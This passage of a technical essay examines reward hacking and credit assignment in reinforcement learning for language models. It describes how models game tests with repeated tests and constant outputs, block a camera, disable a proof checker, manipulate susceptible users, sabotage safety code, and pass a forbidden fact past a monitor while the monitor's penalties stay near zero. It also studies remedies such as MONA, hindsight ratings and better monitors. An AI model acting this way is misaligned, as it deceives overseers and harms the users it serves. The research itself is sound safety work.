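Without a baseline, the sum makes planning more likely and the error less likely, which looks like sensible credit assignment. The minimum makes the first three steps equally less likely. An answer check would also penalize the steps that led to the error, but unlike the minimum, it would penalize the steps after the error too.

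The weakness of the sum appears when the policy can change how many steps it writes:

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| The solution with the error | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| The same, with three more planning steps at 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| Four planning steps and no answer | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Under the sum, three safe but unnecessary steps lift the wrong solution above the correct one. Under the minimum, an extra step can never raise the total. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by weighting each score so that the lowest counts most:

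$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

With T = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the error in the example has more than 99.9% of the weight.

When Cheng and colleagues used the sum, the policy learned to write the highly rated planning steps and leave out the solution, which is slightly different from padding a wrong one. Training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Adding some answer checks did not prevent this. With the minimum, the same model trained stably for more than 200 updates.

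Using the minimum step score still allows the kind of cheating in the last row of the table. A short answer has few steps that could score badly, so stopping early can get a higher reward than solving the problem. At update 270, the model trained on step scores alone began giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or no reply at all. The process reward model gave these high scores because it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Every run that relied only on step scores eventually led to reward hacking. With answer checks on a tenth of the problems, training remained stable.

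Step rewards don't have to encourage padding. RUDDER and TRACE avoid it by rewarding the *change* in a forecast. If a forecast stays at 0.6 for ten steps, rewarding its level gives a total reward of 6, while rewarding its change gives 0.

### The case against leaving the steps unchecked

On the other side of the debate, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that an answer check gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. If the guess is easier to produce, the reward does not push training toward the derivation.

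The 2022 results fit this argument, since the model that learned only from final answers reasoned worse than the one that imitated human solutions. Uesato and colleagues expect a wider gap in other domains, because wrong steps in mathematics usually make the answer wrong too.

A model can also come to rely entirely on a shortcut. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The training reward approached 0.9 within about 50 updates. Performance with the loophole removed peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two. This preliminary experiment used a small model and a deliberate flaw, but it shows that the reward can rise while the model completely loses the skill the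 reward was supposed to measure.

An answer check can also miss flaws that nobody introduced on purpose. In one of the PURE runs, which combined doubled step rewards with answer checks, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. When the researchers gave such responses a reward of 0, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed.

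Anthropic studied the consequences of such shortcuts on a larger scale in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to pass the tests without doing the work. In situations unrelated to those tests, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.

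Safety training with ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks. Presenting the hacks as acceptable in the training prompt worked better. The model still cheated on the tests, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The reward was as flawed as before, so what the model learned from cheating depended partly on how the instructions described it. The study does not estimate how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model about the hacks and chose tasks where the hacks would work. It also did not test whether step rewards would have prevented the problem.

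When the outcome reward is a user's rating, the policy can exploit the user to earn more reward. Uesato and colleagues raised the possibility in 2022 that an assistant rewarded for overall satisfaction might steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with simulated users on tasks that included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings and questions about politics, and found that manipulation and deception emerged reliably.

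In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A random audit of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. The researchers also tried additional safety training and language-model judges that filtered out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

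That last result weakens the case for learned supervision as a general remedy, since a judge that reads every conversation can also miss certain problems. Scoring the steps of written reasoning also risks teaching the model to hide its reasoning from the overseer. Still, none of these experiments supports the idea that an outcome reward is safe because it is simple. The users were simulated, so the rates may differ with real people, but a model rated by real people would still have an incentive to please the susceptible ones.

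### A bad score or badly divided credit

Much of the dispute confuses bad scoring with bad credit assignment. The scoring is bad if an episode in which the assistant cheats gets a higher total reward than an honest one, or the same reward for less effort. Credit assignment is bad if the honest episode gets the higher total but training still makes the wrong steps more likely. Comparing the two episodes' totals is usually enough to tell which fault is present.

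Better credit assignment makes a flawed score more harmful. In a variant of the earlier two-file example, the model chooses between a real fix, which passes the tests in 20% of attempts, and a shortcut, which passes them in 30%, and it tries each half the time. With episodic credit, the average push towards the shortcut is 0.025 per attempt, and it takes about 75 attempts for this signal to match the noise. With perfect credit, the shortcut has an advantage of +0.05 and the real fix −0.05, so every attempt pushes the model towards the shortcut by exactly 0.025, with no noise.

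Most of the failures above come from the score:

| Finding | Fault | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers after wrong reasoning (Uesato and colleagues) | Score | The answer check pays the same for good and bad reasoning |
| Use of a loophole in mathematics (Deng and colleagues) | Score | The loophole pays more than solving the problem |
| Cheating on coding tests (Anthropic) | Score | The tests pass although the work is not done |
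| Manipulation of susceptible users (Williams and colleagues) | Score | Manipulated users give better ratings |
| Irrelevant or empty replies (Cheng and colleagues) | Score | The process reward model overrates them |
| Planning without solving (Cheng and colleagues) | Score | Every planning step adds to the total |
| Whole solutions in a single step (Cheng and colleagues) | Credit | Solutions with equal totals receive different credit |
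| Preference for a losing move under the bucket brigade (Grefenstette) | Credit | The loss paid 0, but the move gained strength from wins elsewhere |

Cheng and colleagues classify planning without solving as a failure of credit assignment. But replacing the sum of step rewards with the minimum changes which solution scores highest, so it changes the score as well as how training divides it.

Their clearest example of a credit fault came from changing the baseline. They subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more, even if its total reward was the same. The model learned to write each solution as a single step. Subtracting the baseline per token fixed this without changing the reward model.

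The two faults need different remedies. Shapley values, continuations and better critics can correct how a sound score is divided, but none of them would have stopped the model in the loophole experiment. Deng and colleagues instead restricted training to the directions in which a short period of clean supervised training had changed the model's weights. True performance remained above 0.5 after two passes through the data, although exploiting the loophole still earned reward. This restriction limits how far the model can learn to exploit a bad score, but it requires clean examples and also limits what else the model can learn.

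Step rewards can correct for a flawed outcome score if the judgement of a step does not depend on how the episode ends. In the last row of the 2022 comparison, each step counted as a separate episode. The process reward model chose the best of 96 candidate steps, and later scores had no effect on the choice. Uesato and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to influence users, because an action that makes a user easier to please later gets no reward for that effect. MONA, a more recent training method, develops this idea further. The protection fails when the judge does not understand an action's effects, because an action that looks harmless on its own still gets full reward.

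## When does outcome reward teach a cheat spread over several steps?

Most outcome training sends the final reward back to all earlier steps, including any that made the final check easier to fool. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking is when one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when an assistant flatters a user. Multi-step reward hacking is when the policy earns a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, where at least two of the steps are necessary for that return and none of them is sufficient alone.

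### Two steps that pay only together

Suppose an assistant writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover different cases. The program's score is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The assistant can write ten different tests or repeat one test ten times. It can then solve the problem or write a program that always returns the same value. With invented figures, the rewards are:

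| Tests | Program | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different | Real solution | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| One repeated | Real solution | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ten different | Constant value | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| One repeated | Constant value | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

By itself, repeating the test earns the same reward as honest work, and returning a constant earns 0.75 less. Doing both earns 0.15 more than honest work, because the constant passes the repeated test and is shorter than a real solution.

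In a group of eight attempts, with five honest ones and one for each of the other rows, the average total is 0.825. If the trainer subtracts this average, as Dr. GRPO does, every token of an honest attempt gets +0.075 and every token of the full cheat gets +0.225. The tokens of the repeated test also get +0.225, although the judge scored it no higher than the others.

An accurate critic would also assign a higher value to the repeated test. If the assistant returns a constant with probability q whatever tests it has written, the expected reward for the program is 0.80 + 0.15q after the repeated test and 0.80 − 0.75q after ten different ones. Even at q = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.09 higher after the repeated test, mainly because that test lets a useless program pass. The critic would be assigning credit correctly for this score, so the error is in the score itself.

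### Influence, exploration and reach

Training teaches a cheat spread over several steps only if an early step can change how later ones are judged. When software compares an answer with a fixed key, the model's reasoning can't change the key. Agents often have more influence over how they are judged. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list rewritten tests, tampered logs and misleading camera angles as ways to get a reward by changing what the overseer observes.

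The assistant must also try both steps in the same attempt before training can reward the combination. If it repeats the test in 5% of attempts and independently returns a constant in 5%, it does both in one attempt out of 400, and at least one such attempt appears in about 2% of groups of eight. But the assistant can learn the steps one at a time. Repeating the test gets credit whenever it lets a faulty program pass, and as repetition becomes more common, the assistant has more chances to learn that returning a constant is enough.

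Finally, the assistant learns the cheat only if credit for the program reaches back to the tests. Weakening that link slows the learning, but the trainer has to cut off the later reward completely to remove the incentive to repeat the test. With a discount factor of 0.1, a later gain of 0.15 still counts for 0.015 at the first step. The rationality theorem requires shares of credit that fall steeply for earlier steps, which would have a similar effect.

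### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", makes that cut. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s_i that maximizes the current reward plus all expected later rewards:

$$\pi_{\text{ordinary}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

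MONA drops the sum and replaces it with an overseer's judgement:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

The immediate reward r^I is what the action earns at once. The approval r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

The overseer's approval replaces the critic's forecast in a temporal-difference method. A critic is trained on the rewards the assistant obtained, so its forecast for the repeated test rises once the cheat starts working. The overseer's estimate rises only if the overseer sees why the test helps.

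MONA removes the incentive to set up the cheat even if the overseer doesn't recognize it. In the table, both kinds of tests earn 0.10, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the repeated one. But if the assistant repeats the test anyway, MONA still rewards the constant more than the real solution (0.95 versus 0.80), so the incentive to exploit an existing opportunity remains.

A trainer can keep the standard policy-gradient software. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval where the reward doesn't already contain it, then update the model as usual. They also describe versions that count the rewards of the next few steps and use approval for everything beyond them.

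### Which future states the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could get more reward by controlling. Let s_i now be the state that action a_i produces. When an agent trained with MONA chooses a_i, it has an incentive to control s_i and the two rewards r_i^I and r_i^A, but no later state or reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control s_i, r_i and every later state and reward in the episode.

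The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An earlier result showed that an agent has an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action through X to a reward that counts towards the objective.

1. In ordinary training, a_i affects s_i, which affects s_{i+1} and so on up to any later state s_j, which determines r_j. All these rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control everything on the path.
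2. Under MONA, only r_i^I and r_i^A count when the agent chooses a_i. The paths to them run through s_i and stop there.
3. Later states affect only later rewards, which don't count for a_i. No path through a later state therefore reaches a reward that counts.

The agent still has an incentive to influence its approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad step is useful. The third step of the proof assumes that approval does not depend on later states. If the overseer waits to see those states before giving approval, the diagram gains an arrow from them to r_i^A, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

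MONA also earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could expect to earn after it. This is because MONA chooses the best next action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Imitation could at best match the expert. But the guarantee applies to the reward as specified, so if the approval came from a policy that was optimal for a flawed reward, MONA would learn to cheat too.

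### Ten copies of the same test

The example of the tests and the program simplifies an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests, which a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored for validity and correctness but not for coverage. It then wrote a program, which was scored on the model's own tests. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program, and longer programs lost points.

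Both training methods used these rewards and ran ten times with different random seeds. Only ordinary training credited the tests with the reward for the program. It reached a higher training reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the model never saw. MONA's programs did clearly better on those tests. The researchers plot these scores over training but don't state final values.

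The transcripts show the cheat developing gradually. After 300 to 400 updates, both models wrote reasonable programs, but the ordinarily trained model already wrote narrower tests. For a problem about capitalizing words in a string, it tested only single words or an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. After about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model tested the same sorted list ten times for a sorting problem and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinarily trained model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

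Exploration alone doesn't explain the difference, because both models tried such strategies during training but only the ordinary one adopted them. The setup was artificial in another way. Gemini already solved these problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They suspect this affected exploration. The episodes also had only two steps, far fewer than a real software task.

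### Blocking the camera

A second experiment used longer episodes in a much simpler world. On a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes, an agent had up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole undetected, and then pushing in the blocking box. The training reward was 1 for each box. The true reward was 1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for the second, so cheating earned a training reward of 2 but a true reward of 0, before a small penalty for each move.

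Farquhar and colleagues trained small neural networks with PPO, ten times with ordinary credit and ten times with MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released. The averages in the last two columns follow from these rates and leave out the penalty for moves:

| Training | Cheats | Pushes in one box | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
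| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers started the agent from a policy that always cheated, to check that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the cheat. In all three trials, the agent unlearned the cheat and learned to push in one box.

They also varied how many steps back credit could reach, using value iteration, which calculates the best action instead of learning it by trial and error. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended when credit reached back one step, but was more likely to block the camera when credit reached further. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, a longer reach was still safe. A developer could therefore allow some planning if they knew that the shortest cheat took many steps, but in practice nobody knows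 this in advance.

The approval in these tests was unusually good. The researchers calculated it from a policy that was optimal for the true reward, so it already included the goal that the training reward missed. They added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. With noisier approval, the one-step agent did the task less consistently, and the agent needed a longer reach to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a reach at which the agent did well without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer reach to do the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

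### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to improve approval is to carry out the step and see what results. Farquhar and colleagues did this in a third task, where a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The summary was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, though knowing it would have made the decision easier to get right. In one version of MONA, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval.

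The hacking returned when the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account. Freezing the second model had removed the first model's incentive to cooperate with a future version of itself, but it was still rewarded for cooperating with the frozen one. Approval from a language model that read the summary without trying it out did not bring the hacking back.

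Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes, starting with the safest:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how useful the step would be if the overseer finished the task | Rejects steps that the overseer could not follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful it would be if the assistant continued | Rewards only what the overseer understands |
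| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | May foresee that a cheat will pay and approve it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The step can steer the overseer into completing the cheat |
| The assistant finishes the task in a simulator | Has most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| The assistant finishes the task in reality | Is ordinary training |

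They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. They have not measured how quickly safety declines from one row to the next.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the test-writing task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A developer therefore has to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If one step covers the whole repair of a program, the model can do all its cheating within that step.

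Removing the incentive to cheat also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent can carry out the first half of a cheat because it happens to look useful, and a model may have picked up a tendency to cheat before this training began.

MONA's main drawback is that it can lose good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. Accepting that loss would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense when the score is unreliable and nobody can tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

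### Judging advice after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for the opposite policy, in which people judge an action only after they know its consequences. They argue that a user who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant that falsely says a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating if the customer rates it before opening the box.

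In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer acts on the assistant's advice and rates it only after the result has been simulated. The model that simulates the result doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence, so if the television lacks 8K resolution, the customer finds out regardless of what the assistant said. Even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to lie, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on the assistant's words.

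The theory also shows why it helps to look further ahead. If a rater sees the first N steps of the consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 9 when N = 0, about 1.1 when N = 20 and 0.05 when N = 50.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise on products, restaurants and courses. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the results and gave the ratings. Utility was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

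The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and utility was +0.18. Utility was still +0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the results.

A study with 200 people then compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, both trained with DPO on simulated ratings:

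| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice and that hindsight reduces the problem. But the participants did not provide the training ratings, and each scenario had a clear requirement that the product either met or did not. It is much harder to simulate whether a medical treatment or a career change was good advice.

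### When foresight and hindsight conflict

Farquhar and colleagues respond that RLHS addresses a single-step hack and that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible. They cite their loan experiment, where the hacking returned when approval was based on a simulated result.

The two recommendations conflict when the assistant can influence the evidence of success. In the shopping task, the television's resolution was fixed before the conversation began, but in the test-writing task, the model produced the evidence that all ten tests had passed. A rater who saw that result would be more likely to approve the repeated test than one who had seen only the tests. Results from separate tests that the assistant could neither see nor change would show that the program was useless.

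MONA, however, offers little protection against the false claim about the television. The claim takes one step, so there is no later reward to cut off, and an overseer who can't check the resolution may approve the claim. For this kind of advice, a trainer can use both methods by limiting credit to the single answer and showing the rater a result that the assistant could not have altered.

For longer tasks, a trainer could use the results of past attempts to teach the overseer instead of rewarding the assistant directly. The overseer would then judge each new step before its result was known. This would work only if the past results came from reliable checks. An overseer trained on the flawed score would learn that high scores tend to follow repeated tests, and would approve repeated tests for that reason.

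Heath tested something close to this in the camera world. He trained two simple classifiers on the agent's moves, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval.

Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most settings only once. So the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe or merely too weak to teach anything. His work also doesn't independently replicate the original PPO result, because the 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from the released data, not new training runs.

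### Reading the transcript

If an overseer could reliably spot cheating in a finished run, developers could penalize it and keep the benefits of long-range credit. Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring before resorting to MONA, but warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. For example, an agent whose malicious code sets off a scanner might learn to compress the code.

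In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tested how much a transcript reveals. They first had people label 456 runs, selected from more than 31,000 public runs by AI agents on three benchmarks. Of these, 314 contained reward hacking, with 419 separate exploits. The selection included runs where researchers had deliberately provoked cheating, so it doesn't show how common cheating is. It also doesn't show that outcome training caused the cheating.

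Some of the exploits needed several steps. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. It switched off part of the checker through a setting in its submission, then submitted an invalid proof. Neither step would have been enough alone, but together they earned the full reward. Across the labelled runs, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through and the median first success at 76%, so looking only at the start or the final answer would miss much of what happened.

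For the main test, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks where the task files alone could not show whether an agent had cheated. They set up 144 workable cases, a mix of honest runs and directed exploits. A detector based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the task, the transcript and the final score, and was right 36% of the time.

The paper's own system, BenchShield, also records what happens outside the transcript, such as which files reach the grader and where the score comes from. It reached a verdict in 126 cases and was right in 121 of them, or 96%. Counting the 18 cases without a verdict as failures would lower its accuracy to 84%.

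The Lean run shows why the additional records matter. The agent also tried to edit a stored build file, but the edit never reached the grader. A reader of the transcript sees two suspicious changes and can't easily tell which one produced the reward.

The researchers tested only one detector, on tasks they chose to require evidence from the run itself, so the 36% doesn't measure how well transcript reading works in general. The detector had to say yes or no to whether the agent had cheated, and guessing would be right about half the time if both answers were equally common. The low score may therefore partly reflect how the detector was set up. Transcript reading was clearly inadequate in this test, but a better detector might have scored higher with the same text.

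Zheng and colleagues also examined restrictions on what the agent can reach. For four of their seven types of weakness, running the grader in a separate environment blocked the exploits in 82–95% of the affected tasks. This stops an early step from influencing the later grading, so credit can still reach back over the whole episode. None of the restrictions helped when a grader treated a crash as a success, or when an agent could pass its checks without doing the task. A separate grader would not have stopped the model that wrote ten identical tests, because writing the tests was part of its task.

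## When do steps or agents that share a reward coordinate out of sight?

Two steps can also cooperate through a signal that means nothing to a reader, unlike the ten identical tests, which any reader could see were the same. A shared reward can be enough to create such a signal. The simplest model of this is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees one of two states, 1 or 2, and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both win if the act matches the state. The signals start with no meaning, and the players cannot agree on one beforehand.

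### Learning a code from successes

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) had the players choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player returns the drawn ball after every round and, after a win, adds another of the same kind.

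This is additive profit sharing with equal shares. The number of balls represents a rule's strength, and a success adds the same amount to both choices that led to it. Useless loops can't build up credit because each player chooses only once per episode.

In the four rounds below, the first is an example from the paper and the others are invented. The sender's and receiver's urns always hold matching numbers, so one weight per pairing of state and signal is enough:

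| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | 1 with A | 1 with B | 2 with A | 2 with B | Chance of winning next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Loss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Win | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 58.7% |

After four rounds, A has begun to mean state 2 and B to mean state 1. If a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities that the sender sends A in states 1 and 2, and r_A and r_B are the probabilities that the receiver chooses act 1 after A and B, then:

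$$P(\text{win}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a_1-a_2)(r_A-r_B)$$

The first bracket measures how differently the sender signals in the two states, and the second measures how differently the receiver responds to the two signals. If either bracket is zero, the players win half the time, whatever the value of the other. A multi-step reward hack is similar in that neither part raises the reward without the other.

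At the start both brackets are zero, so neither player gains on average by changing first. A single lucky win moves both brackets slightly away from zero, and from then on each player's tendency reinforces the other's. The formula doesn't depend on the urns, so reinforcement fine-tuning would push two steps in the same direction.

Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the urn players' success rate approaches 100%. Each of the two possible codes emerges half the time. The proof follows each pairing's share x of the total weight and combines the shares into one number:

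$$Q = x_{1A}\,x_{2B} - x_{1B}\,x_{2A}$$

1. Q is zero when the signal carries no information about the state. It is +1/4 under one perfect code and −1/4 under the other.
2. The average change in Q has the same sign as Q, so any lean towards one code tends to grow.
3. Random variation keeps Q from settling at zero. In the table, Q moves from 0 to −0.04 after the first win and reaches −0.10 after the fourth round.
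4. No state or signal loses its whole share of the weight, so the only places left for the process to settle are the two perfect codes.

The theorem describes what happens in the long run and gives no number of rounds.

### Imperfect codes

With three states, three signals and three acts, the players may get stuck. Suppose the sender sends signal A in both state 1 and state 2, and sends either B or C in state 3. The receiver is always right in state 3 but has to guess between acts 1 and 2 after A, so the players win two thirds of the time. They could do better if C came to mean state 2. But if the sender tries C in state 2, the receiver will almost certainly choose act 3 and both will lose.

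Simulations by Argiento and colleagues sometimes ended in such codes, but converged so slowly that the researchers were unsure whether the codes would last. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, answered the question for any number of equally likely states. They proved that the chance of success rises on average and settles at a level that may be below the best possible. Any arrangement that links states and signals in groups, each with only one state or only one signal, has a positive probability of emerging. The success rate is then the number of groups divided by the number of states, so five states and five signals in four groups give 80%.

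A different problem arises when some states are more likely than others. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always chooses act 1 succeeds 90% of the time. Simulations suggest that learners can settle on this strategy even with only two states. However, simulated players also learned to signal through an intermediary, and to signal when two senders each saw only part of the state.

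### What an overseer can read

Both perfect codes win every time, so the reward doesn't favor the one a third party would understand. An overseer can work out a two-signal code after a few rounds, but only if they see the states as well as the signals.

Unlike the urn players, assistants begin outcome training with words that already have meanings. In the game, unequal starting weights change the odds of each code, and a model trained on human text starts with weights that strongly favour ordinary language. This probably keeps much of what it writes readable. But the outcome reward does nothing to preserve those meanings, and if a readable message is penalised, the model can earn more reward by using a different one.

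A single assistant needs such signals only when a later step has less information than an earlier one. If the whole conversation is still available, the later step can use the original facts. Summaries, notes for a later session and handovers to another agent leave some of those facts out. The same model may also write and interpret the message, so training can adjust how it encodes and decodes information at the same time. The overseer's task is harder than in the game because any fact in a long conversation could be the "state".

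Agents paid for a joint result can behave in three ways that the reward alone does not fully separate:

| Behaviour | Effect of removing the agent's contribution | Can the overseer follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful coordination | The reward falls | Yes |
| Free riding | The reward stays the same | Often |
| Hidden coordination | The reward falls | No |

### Credit for individual agents

Suppose one agent writes a repair that works 80% of the time, and a second agent's review raises the success rate to 85%. If each receives the full joint reward, reviewing raises the second agent's expected reward, but the learning signal is weak. When the second agent reviews in half of the attempts, the average push towards reviewing is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per attempt. The accumulated push matches the noise only after about 230 attempts.

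A third agent that does nothing useful gets the same positive credit after every success. As with harmless loops, policy-gradient training on average neither reinforces nor discourages its useless actions. Splitting the reward can favor idleness. If four agents share it equally and each is penalized 0.02 for the text it writes, the reviewer gains 0.05/4 = 0.0125 from reviewing but loses 0.02, so training would teach it to stop. The bound on shared rewards in profit sharing would also leave the reviewer with almost nothing.

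Comparing the outcome with and without each agent's contribution assigns credit more precisely. If a review is worthless without a repair, the writer gets a credit of 0.85, the reviewer 0.05 and the idle agent 0. C3 and CCPO, two recent methods for training teams of language models, use counterfactual comparisons of this general kind. Such comparisons can undervalue agents that duplicate each other's work. If two agents find the same necessary fact, removing either changes nothing, so both get 0, whereas a Shapley value would give each half the credit.

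Crediting each step or agent more accurately doesn't remove hidden coordination, and may strengthen it. In the signalling game with a perfect code, replacing the signal with a random one lowers the success rate from 100% to 50%. The sender's credit is therefore 0.5, whether or not anyone else can read the code. A method that measures this contribution accurately will reinforce the code faster than one that spreads credit evenly.

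### Information passed between two steps

Farquhar and colleagues observed something close to this in their loan task, where the model decides from its own summary. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. To find out whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, but the score hardly changed for the model trained with MONA, which gives the summary no credit for the later decision. The pattern held across five training runs of each kind.

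The overseer can run this test without decoding anything, but needs a guess about which fact the model is passing on and a way to change only that fact.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out of the summary and passed the information on, so the penalty did not cause the concealment. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance shaped what it explored.

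Pairing the trained model's summaries with a frozen decision-maker showed that the first strategy needed little coordination between the two steps, while a better one that appeared later did need it. This fits the formula for the signalling game. The decision step already responded slightly to differences between summaries, so the summary step had something to build on. The episodes had only two steps and the data made the forbidden fact unusually valuable, so the experiment shows that ordinary outcome training can produce hidden coordination, but not how often it does.

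### Pressure on written reasoning

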